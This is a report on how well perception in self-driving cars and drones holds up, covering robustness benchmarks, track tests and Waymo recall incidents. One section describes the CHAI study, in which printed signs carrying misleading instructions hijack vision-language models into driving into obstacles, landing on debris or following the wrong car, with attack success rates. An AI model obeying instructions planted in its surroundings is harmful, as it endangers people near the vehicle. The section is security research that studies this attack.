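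The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate seems too confident, because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four. They also measured what the car showed the driver, not whether an automated car would have stopped.

### Printed words that change a model's decision

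A vision-language model can read a temporary notice or recognise an object from a written description, which helps in rare scenes. But it may also treat misleading words in the scene as instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in material the model processes instead of giving it to the model directly.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks with printed or digitally added signs on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download and run. The attacker could not change the vehicle's software but knew its task and standing instructions, and could try out signs on the same model beforehand. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* announced that the team would present the work at an IEEE conference in 2026.

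There were three main tasks:

- **Driving:** DriveLM, a research system, answers a series of questions about a street photograph and then chooses an action such as stopping or turning.
- **Emergency landing:** a drone chooses between two rooftops, one empty and one crowded with people.
- **Aerial tracking:** CloudTrack, a research system for drones, looks for an object that matches a written description, here a police car from a particular department. An object detector finds the cars, and the vision-language model decides which one matches.

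An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. With GPT-4o, this happened in 81.8% of driving cases, 72.8% of landing cases and 92.0% of tracking cases. Press reports repeated the figure of "up to 95.5%" for CloudTrack from the paper's introduction. The averages in the main results table are 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL.

Those results are for the images the researchers used to design the signs. The next table covers images they kept back. The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway.

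| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The signs affected GPT-4o much more than InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at reading text, so making a vehicle better at reading real notices may also make it easier to mislead. InternVL often gave the driving answer the attacker wanted even when there was no sign, so its 51.3% includes many errors that the attack did not cause.

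The police-car task shows why better recognition alone would not solve the problem. Without an attack, the model sensibly rejected an unmarked police car because it had no department markings. When the researchers put the department's name on a civilian car, the model read the name correctly but could not check who had put it there, so it accepted the car as its target.

### From answers to movement

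The main tests measured the model's answers to individual images. The researchers also ran a closed-loop landing test in a simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign declaring it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs, even though altitude, viewing angle and lighting kept changing.

They then used a small robotic car in a university building, with a second robot blocking its way. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to continue in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the second robot and 92.5% with one beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These results show that the signs work when printed and under different lighting, but a small robot in a corridor is a much simpler test than a car in traffic.

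In one of these tests, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of collision but still recommended moving forward. Its stated reason was that the sign suggested it was safe. Even a complete list of objects from the detector would not have prevented a crash.

### Defences and vehicles in service

Burbano and colleagues propose several defences for future work but do not report results for them. A filter could check the image or the model's answer for suspicious text. Developers could also train models to resist instructions that appear in a scene, or adapt methods that guarantee a correct answer when a patch covers only a limited part of the image.

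A vehicle could avoid these attacks by ignoring all text, but it would also ignore a road worker's handwritten warning. Accepting only authenticated signs has a similar drawback, because a public street has no fixed list of people who may give directions. The researchers argue that the vehicle should instead judge whether an instruction suits the surroundings and the task. A separate rule against driving into a detected obstacle could have stopped the robotic car regardless of the sign, but it would not help CloudTrack choose the right police car.

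GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may react differently to the same signs. The underlying problem remained at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, succeeded at least once in over 30% of test cases when attackers had ten attempts. The article does not say that those tests involved signs or vehicles.

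The CHAI paper does not identify any production vehicle that uses DriveLM, CloudTrack or its landing system, but it notes that some commercial drone controllers let users connect off-the-shelf models such as GPT-4o. Waymo's in-service robotaxis include a vision-language model alongside their separate trajectory check. The CHAI experiments did not include a Waymo car, so their success rates cannot be applied to Waymo's robotaxis.

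## What robustness benchmarks measure

Tests of a single sign, outfit or vehicle are hard to compare because each research team uses its own models and conditions. A robustness benchmark gives every model the same altered data and scores the answers by the same rules. The meaning of the scores depends on which alterations the designers chose and which answers they counted as correct.

### How a benchmark is built

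Most robustness benchmarks start from a labeled test set. Researchers run a model on the original, or clean, data and again after adding an artificial fault called a corruption, such as fog or blur, at several strengths. They then compare the scores. The original labels usually still apply because the scene is the same, so researchers don't have to record real bad weather or label the data again.

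Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, built KITTI-C and nuScenes-C in this way from KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used collections of camera and lidar recordings. They designed 27 corruptions, each with five strengths:

- four kinds of weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight
- ten sensor faults, such as noisy images, missing lidar points or a narrowed lidar view
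- three effects of motion: blur from the car's own speed, errors in correcting a lidar scan for the car's movement, and objects that move fast
- eight changes to individual objects, such as skewing or rotating them
- two alignment faults, in which the camera and lidar no longer match in direction or in time

KITTI-C has only 24 of these, because KITTI lacks the data needed for the other three.

### Average precision and relative loss

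The usual score for a detector is average precision, which combines two simpler measures:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes the detector returned

recall = real objects found / all real objects

If a scene contains ten pedestrians and the detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Lowering the detection threshold normally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the mean precision across many levels of recall, 40 in KITTI-C. A detector scores 100 if it finds every object without a false alarm.

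KITTI-C counts a detected box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% for cars, or 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. For a car 4 metres long, a box of exactly the right size fails if it is more than about 70 centimetres too far forward or back. The benchmark then counts both a miss and a false alarm, although a real planner might still have braked for the box.

Average precision also ignores the confidence threshold a car uses, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If fog cut every score to a sixth of its clear-weather value, the order and the average precision would not change. But no score could then exceed 0.17, so a car with a threshold of 0.20 would discard every box.

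Dong and colleagues average the precision scores over all corruptions and strengths. They also calculate how much of the clean score a detector loses:

relative loss = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

The two measures can rank the same detectors differently. The table shows nuScenes-C results from *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for the camera-only detector BEVFormer and the lidar-only detector CenterPoint. The formula gives the relative losses.

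| Detector | Clean score | Score in fog | Relative loss in fog | Score in snow | Relative loss in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 41.7 | 32.8 | 21% | 5.7 | 86% |
| CenterPoint | 59.3 | 43.8 | 26% | 55.9 | 6% |

In fog, BEVFormer is more robust than CenterPoint by relative loss, but CenterPoint still scores higher, so the score in fog is more useful for choosing a detector for foggy roads. Relative loss is better for identifying the conditions a given detector handles badly, as BEVFormer's sharp drop in snow shows.

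### Results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors, including three on a third benchmark, Waymo-C. The detectors that were most accurate on clean data also tended to score highest on corrupted data, so these benchmarks partly measure general accuracy. Motion corruptions reduced accuracy the most. Detectors that combined cameras and lidar were the most robust, while camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to image corruptions. Standard ways of varying the training data improved robustness only a little.

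Newer detectors have almost closed the gap for weather. Song and colleagues' RoboDistill combines lidar with an image network adapted from the Segment Anything Model, a vision foundation model trained on 11 million images. The table gives the scores of its largest version, averaged over the five strengths.

| Corruption | KITTI-C, cars | nuScenes-C, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 70.5 |
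| Snow | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 86.8 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 68.0 |
| Fast-moving object | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| Skewed object | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Narrowed lidar view | not included | 47.3 |

RoboDistill's high scores on the weather tests show only how well it handles types of corruption used in its training. Before training the detector, Song and colleagues trained its image network to restore driving images that they had damaged with the benchmark's own corruption types. The detector scored 86.8 in KITTI-C rain with this network and 56.8 with the ordinary Segment Anything Model. The ordinary model also lacked the extra training on driving images, so training on the corruptions may not account for the full 30-point difference.

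Fast-moving objects remain difficult even after this practice. Dong and colleagues simulate them by shifting the lidar points inside each object's box and blurring that part of the image. Shifted points lead to shifted boxes, which easily fail KITTI-C's 70% overlap rule. The nuScenes score compares the centres of the boxes and tolerates larger errors. This may be why RoboDistill lost 40% of its score on KITTI-C but only 16% on nuScenes-C.

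### RoboDrive and RoboSense

The 2024 RoboDrive competition, for which 140 teams registered, banned training with corruptions similar to those in the test data. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 camera corruptions and three lidar failures. The table shows the organisers' baseline model and the winner for each task.

| Task | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects with cameras | 22.8 | 52.1 |
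| Detecting objects with cameras and lidar | 39.1 | 49.7 |
| Mapping lanes and road areas | 15.7 | 48.8 |
| Labelling occupied space around the car | 8.7 | 22.3 |
| Estimating distance (average error, lower is better) | 30.4% | 18.7% |

Both detection scores give half their weight to average precision and half to errors in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes. The camera-only winner, DeepVision, more than doubled the baseline's score. It randomly removed or rescaled fine and coarse patterns in its training images, which varied the images without copying the test corruptions. Other successful teams combined several frames or used large pretrained vision models.

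DeepVision averaged 52.1, but its scores ranged from 71.2 with one type of random image noise to 36.7 in fog, where no team scored above 38. The average gives every corruption equal weight, so zoom blur, which a fixed car camera should rarely produce, counts as much as fog or low light.

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that varied more than image quality. One task changed where the lidar sat on the car. The baseline's average precision was 60.5 and the winner's was 78.4, without retraining for each new position. In another task, robots moved through simulated buildings with moving people. The winning robot reached its goal in 66% of runs, compared with 54% for the baseline, but it still collided with a person in 32% of runs.

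A third task asked vision-language models questions about driving scenes, some with corrupted images. The winner scored 61.0 overall and the baseline 43.5. Recognising that an image is damaged is evidently a different skill from understanding what it still shows. In the final round, the winner answered every question about the corruption correctly, but only 53% of the multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, compared with 79% for the baseline.

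### Small objects and moving cameras

RoboSense also had two tasks with drones, though neither tested a camera drone that detects or follows people. In one, a model had to find the aerial image that matched a written description. The winner ranked the right image first for 38% of descriptions, compared with 25% for the baseline. The other task applied lidar detectors trained on car data to data from drones and four-legged robots. The baseline's average precision for cars was 45% on the drone data. On the robot data, the winning team averaged 58.5% across cars and pedestrians.

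Camera tests designed for cars do not transfer directly to drones, because a person seen from above can be tiny. A person half a metre across appears about 6 pixels wide to a drone hovering 100 metres directly overhead, if the camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 80 degrees. If the detector places its box 3 pixels to one side, the box overlaps the true one by only 33% and fails KITTI-C's requirement for pedestrians. The same error on a person 60 pixels wide leaves an overlap of 90%.

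Corruptions also affect small objects differently. A blur that spreads each point over 6 pixels softens the outline of a large object but merges a small one with the ground. The same blur is therefore a much harder test from the air, where objects appear smaller, and a benchmark for drones would need to report results by object size.

The camera's own movement also makes tracking harder. If a drone turns at 30 degrees per second and records 30 frames per second, objects near the centre of the image shift by about 20 pixels per frame. A stationary person's bounding box then no longer overlaps the one from the previous frame. A tracker that did not correct for the turn would either lose the person or calculate a speed of over 50 metres per second. A useful test would vary the movement of the target and the drone separately, because a single tracking score cannot show which caused a failure.

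### Changing one factor at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) argue that a single robustness score doesn't show what caused a failure. They describe each driving environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They train a model in one environment, then change one, two or three factors and measure how often it still drives successfully.

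The tests run in VISTA, a simulator that turns real recordings into scenes in which the car can steer differently from the original driver. A full run lasts 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or about 7 seconds. A run succeeds unless an event such as a collision or leaving the road stops it early. The table gives the average drop in success compared with the training environment.

| Change | Drop in success |
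|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Night to day | 67% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81% |

The paper's abstract lists the two 31% drops as the largest from a single factor, but its results include the much larger drops for night to day and autumn to spring. The paper does not explain the autumn figure. The autumn model it describes was trained on a single recording, so a lack of training data may be part of the cause.

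An urban scene and darkness together removed 29% of successes, less than the 52% expected if each independently removed 31%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore useful edges at night. Alternatively, the recordings may differ in ways the five factors do not capture. The best model, trained on rural summer days, succeeded in 61% of city runs on a dry day, 81% in rain and 85% at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make city driving easier, and something particular to the dry daytime recordings could produce this pattern.

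The type of model mattered more than most of the factors. On average across the unfamiliar environments, a convolutional network succeeded in 40% of runs. A vision transformer, which compares patches from across the whole image, succeeded in 57%. Transformers that received frozen features from the foundation models DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 succeeded in 84%, 86% and 89% respectively. But the BLIP-2 version took about 2.4 seconds per image, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels 32 metres, while the DINO version took about 40 milliseconds.

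Training on 14 summer recordings instead of 5 raised the success rate from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. Mallak and Maalouf also report a gain of 11.8 points from the same increase in recordings, but that comparison used spring recordings for the smaller set and summer recordings for the larger one. In some tests, the choice of recordings had a larger effect than the number. When one factor changed, a model trained on five winter recordings succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 65% for a model trained on five summer recordings.

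### A stop sign in fog and darkness

The NIST study by Vassilev and colleagues also varies several factors together, but it measures detection of a single stop sign. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approaches the sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors process the same images. The first set of tests has 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4), which combine three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with a sign that is either clear or obstructed in one of three ways. Another 1,056 scenarios add more extreme weather, more obstacles and altered signs.

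The detectors pass if their average confidence score reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.6 metres from the sign, which is roughly the car's stopping distance on dry asphalt. Fog and a low sun lowered performance most. When an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the average score was close to zero at 25.6 metres and did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13.6 metres away.

An unusual appearance alone caused a failure in perfect weather. When the researchers changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture, the average score was about 0.65 at 44 metres, fell to 0.15 at 32 metres and recovered only to 0.40 at the stopping distance. A score that falls as the car approaches could make the planner cancel braking it has already begun.

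The "low sun" result is more about darkness than glare. The lowest setting in the first set of tests puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the paper describes as night. But the paper attributes one failure at this setting to glare from the sun ahead of the car, and a real sun below the horizon could not cause glare.

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. At 10 miles per hour, the average score was high from 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, then recovered. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres. A system that treats disagreement between models as its warning signal would miss this kind of failure, because the detectors agreed even though the road was not clear.

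The researchers acknowledge that the real drives support the simulated results only in a general way. CARLA simplifies weather, is not photorealistic and produces sharp images even at high speed. The pass mark is also an average over five detectors. An average of 0.40 could mean that two detectors reported full confidence and three found nothing, so it does not show whether a car with a particular detector would have stopped.

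### Do synthetic corruptions predict real failures?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how artificial corruptions and real conditions affect segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear-weather street images, on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

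The team measured how closely the two sets of scores rose and fell together across models, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

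Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute overall. That holds for choosing between models on average performance, but not for every condition. The correlation for fog is 0.35, so artificial fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in real fog scores. The match for night is probably weak because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker. Even a high correlation shows only that models keep roughly the same order, not that they lose as much performance in real snow as in artificial snow.

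Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so simulating it realistically requires distance information. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues used stereo images, which contain this information, to test person detectors with more realistic haze and blur. Performance sometimes collapsed after changes that people could barely see. In some cases, a detector's performance under simpler effects that ignored distance still predicted its performance under the realistic ones.

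Dong and colleagues accept that a gap exists between simulated and real conditions. They simulate the effect of rain, snow and fog on lidar with physical models, but for cameras they use image effects from the same family that Agnihotri's team tested. To support their approach, they report that detectors' results in artificial weather were consistent with results on real data. They add that real bad-weather recordings usually come from other cities, cars and sensors, so a detector may fail on them because of those differences rather than the weather. The main advantage of adding artificial fog to an existing image is that nothing else changes.

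### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Even if a benchmark imitated fog perfectly, a good score on recorded images would not guarantee safe driving. In an open-loop test, the recording follows the human driver's path whatever the model does. If a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second, an open-loop test that checks its path two seconds ahead measures an error of 20 centimetres, then starts again from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, where the planner's output moves the car, the drift builds up. After ten seconds the car is a metre off course, and its view of the road may be missing from its training data.

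*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop tests cannot measure how other drivers react. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that these tests also often penalise a planner for a safe choice that differs from the human driver's, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. Earlier work had found that the distance between the planned and the human path does not reliably predict closed-loop results. NAVSIM's overall score, which also covers safety and progress, predicts them much better. Across the eight driving models with complete results on both benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90.

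With only eight models, a correlation of 0.90 still allows plenty of disagreement. It would be that high even if every neighboring pair in the ranking swapped places (first with second, third with fourth, and so on). In that case, NAVSIM could separate good models from bad ones but not pick the best. NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop results, while its collision measure had only 0.45, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight models. Very cautious planners did well on NAVSIM but lost points in Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time.

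*DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a closed-loop benchmark based on real traffic, partly defends open-loop testing. In its comparison, the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in the closed loop. The paper suggests that open-loop tests are informative when the recordings contain difficult and varied driving, and that nuScenes is too simple. But two of the better models, UniAD and VAD, did not rank consistently, so the paper still considers closed-loop tests essential. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends using at least one test of each kind.

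KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and the RoboDrive detection tasks measure driving less directly than NAVSIM does, because they score only the list of detected objects. A missed car in the far lane counts as much as a missed car directly ahead. No published correlation like NAVSIM's shows how well their scores predict collisions.

### Cues that the benchmarks leave out

The standard corruptions mostly damage the whole image or the sensor, whereas an unusual cue is often one strange object in a clear image. Mallak and Maalouf's five factors and the repainted streets of navdream also change the whole scene. Skewing or rotating an object in KITTI-C is closer to an unusual cue, but none of the 27 corruptions puts a pedestrian in a costume or gives a car a rare colour. The NIST study is an exception because it alters a single object, a stop sign.

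These benchmarks contain almost no odd movement. KITTI-C represents a fast-moving object as a blurred patch and some displaced lidar points in a single frame. Without a path over time, the object cannot be used to test whether a tracker loses a person who crawls or turns back, or whether the prediction stage wrongly predicts that a towed truck will move in the direction it faces. The benchmarks also lack salient but misleading cues, such as a flashing ambulance, a cyclist printed on a van or a sign with false instructions, so researchers have had to test these cases separately.

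The method explains much of this. Corrupting existing images takes little work because the old labels still apply. Adding a crawling person or a misleading billboard to a test requires new images or a new simulation, new labels and a decision about how the car should respond. Dong and colleagues argue that collections of real road anomalies stay small because such events are rare and expensive to record, and that no benchmark could list every real-world fault. They offer their 27 corruptions as a practical and controllable test. Datasets of unknown objects fill part of the gap, but they test whether a system detects something unfamiliar, not how it responds to strange movement.

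A test that covers every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical as more cues are added. If Vassilev and colleagues had added ten more factors with three levels each, the number of scenarios would have grown from 972 to 57 million. They propose instead testing random samples of the combinations, or searching near scenarios that have already caused problems.

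## Track tests and incidents on public roads

Benchmarks test software on recorded or simulated scenes. Track tests use a finished car on a closed course, so the results also depend on the carmaker's own software, the sensors and the brakes. Public roads add situations that no test team planned, but these have no controlled comparison and often aren't counted reliably.

### What a track test controls

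On a track, engineers can set the car's speed, the dummy's path, the lighting and the clothing, then repeat the run, changing only the condition they want to study. This is why the IIHS clothing tests give such clear evidence that the reflective strips affected the results. The engineers also know how many runs they made, including the uneventful ones, so they can calculate a failure rate.

Consumer programmes such as Euro NCAP and the IIHS in the United States rate new cars on tests of this kind. Comparing cars fairly requires a fixed procedure, but carmakers may then design too narrowly for it, as Kidd and Spivey warned. Adding variations reduces that problem but takes many more runs. Testing each of the 24 low-beam combinations in the clothing study five times would take 120 runs per car, or 360 at three speeds.

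An emergency braking test normally ends when the car stops or hits the dummy, so it cannot reveal an error that begins after the car has stopped correctly. Waymo's robotaxis made this kind of error around school buses.

### How much a clean record proves

Five runs reveal only frequent failures. A car that fails 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of passing all five. If *p* is the true failure rate and the encounters are independent:

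chance of no failures in *n* encounters = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n* when *n* is large

| Encounters without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the AAA tests described earlier, the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all ten of its night runs, but a car that fails in a quarter of such encounters could also do so by luck.

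Even after 300 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If a robotaxi fleet met 1,000 stopped school buses a week, a 1% failure rate would mean ten illegal passes a week. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, far more than any track programme runs for one situation.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but its school-bus problem appeared with a software release dated 20 August. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, argues more generally in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if a failure is new, the earlier miles were driven with different software and did not predict it.

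### School buses in autumn 2025

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm, a small stop sign on a hinge, while children get on or off. Drivers behind the bus must stop and stay stopped, and oncoming drivers must do the same on an undivided road.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed near children getting off the bus, then passed the extended stop arm. The agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

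Waymo explains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it had to submit to NHTSA, that cars stopping or already stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. The company dates the first known event to 22 September too, but describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), so this may not have been the Atlanta encounter.

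The error arose from a software rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, combined with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The new method arrived with the August release and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With its predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

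Waymo does not say which predictions changed. For example, the software may have expected the bus to pull away when it was still loading. Making room for a bus that is about to leave is sensible, but the same movement is dangerous if children are crossing in front of the bus.

The rule existed before August without causing this error, and the new predictions caused it only because the rule acted on them. Waymo's main repair gave waiting for flashing red lights priority over making way. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November.

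The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already updated it, so nobody had to bring in a car. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Another car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video.

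The bus had stopped to pick up students at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind followed it.

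A person gave the wrong answer, but that does not rule out a fault in the car's perception, because the software would not have needed to request help if it had confidently identified the flashing red lights. The NTSB has not said what images the worker saw, how long the worker had to answer, or whether the software could have overridden the reply.

The design also limits how safe the car can be in such cases. If a car asks for help at every school bus and always acts on the answer, and workers wrongly answer "No" one time in 200, the car will illegally pass about one in 200 buses, however good its cameras are. A safer design could treat the answer as one piece of evidence and keep the car waiting while its cameras still detect a stop arm. Some cars would then wait needlessly for a bus with a broken arm, but that is a much smaller problem.

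### The November 2026 recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether Waymo's repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the filing, reports that the agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. Both the total and the number that Waymo itself reported are confidential in the filing.

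Most incidents came after the repair, so the repair did not end them, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and about 35 school weeks passed between the update's completion and the query. If incidents had fallen from three a week to one, there would still have been 27 before the repair and 35 after it. Judging the repair requires the dates of the incidents and the number of buses the cars met in each period.

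The later incidents may also have different causes. The update stopped the software from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over the children's safety, but a remote worker could still misjudge an image. NHTSA is therefore asking both whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations could reflect a real improvement, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. Waymo's first known event, which the company found by monitoring its cars, produced no citation.

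### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, a Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads, so the error was in the car's response to the water rather than its detection.

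Slowing down is right for a shallow puddle, and stopping on a fast road has its own risks. But a camera captures only the surface of the water, not its depth. Water five centimetres deep can look the same as water fifty centimetres deep, particularly when it is muddy and hides the kerb.

The recall covered 3,791 systems. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This reduces how often a car meets deep water, but it does not change how the car responds to a flood somewhere unexpected. NHTSA noted in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report.

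### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone cases are less clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

Waymo blames the Bay Area cars' behaviour on wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. The software may have detected the cones correctly but treated another hazard on the freeway as more important. It may also have treated the cones as separate small obstacles with a gap between them. A detector could draw a box around every cone without indicating to the planner that together they formed a barrier.

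Waymo stopped freeway driving and updated its software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected systems had the update by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in every city. It filed a new recall on 19 November but had no final remedy.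 It stressed that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

These events tend to come in groups. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, all seven Bay Area events happened on another, and on 5 November three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. Cars running the same software tend to repeat one another's mistakes, as they did with the towed pickup in Phoenix. This also makes a record without failures weaker evidence of reliability. If 300 successful encounters came from ten cars at each of 30 closures, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent encounters, and the highest plausible failure rate would be closer to 10% than to 1%.

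### Police officers and dead traffic lights

On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls being confused when first encountering a traffic break but slowing down anyway.

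The police car was a familiar object moving in an unusual way. Nothing published suggests that the Waymo failed to detect it. The Waymo may have predicted that the police car would keep crossing the road and leave a gap, or it may have had no rule for this manoeuvre. Outsiders cannot tell from a video which explanation is right.

A second recall in November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished its update on 6 November. An instruction to stop still applies when a van drives between the officer and the car, but it should not last indefinitely after the officer has left. In the case of the articulated bus, by contrast,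 Cruise's software relied on an old estimate for too long.

In a power cut, a traffic light shows no colour for a detector to recognise, so the software has to identify the signal as present but unlit and then treat the junction as an all-way stop. A single dark frame is not enough evidence, because a flickering LED lamp can also look dark in one image.

San Francisco had a power cut on 20 December 2025, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph of a Waymo stopped on the road that day. The photograph does not show why the car stopped. The car may have failed to interpret an unlit traffic light, or it may have been waiting for help or stopping as designed.

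A power cut would be especially hard for a system that depends on remote workers, because every car needs help at once. If 500 cars each reached a dead traffic light every two minutes and asked for advice, they would send 250 requests a minute. At 20 seconds per answer, 83 people would be continuously busy.

### Finding the part that failed

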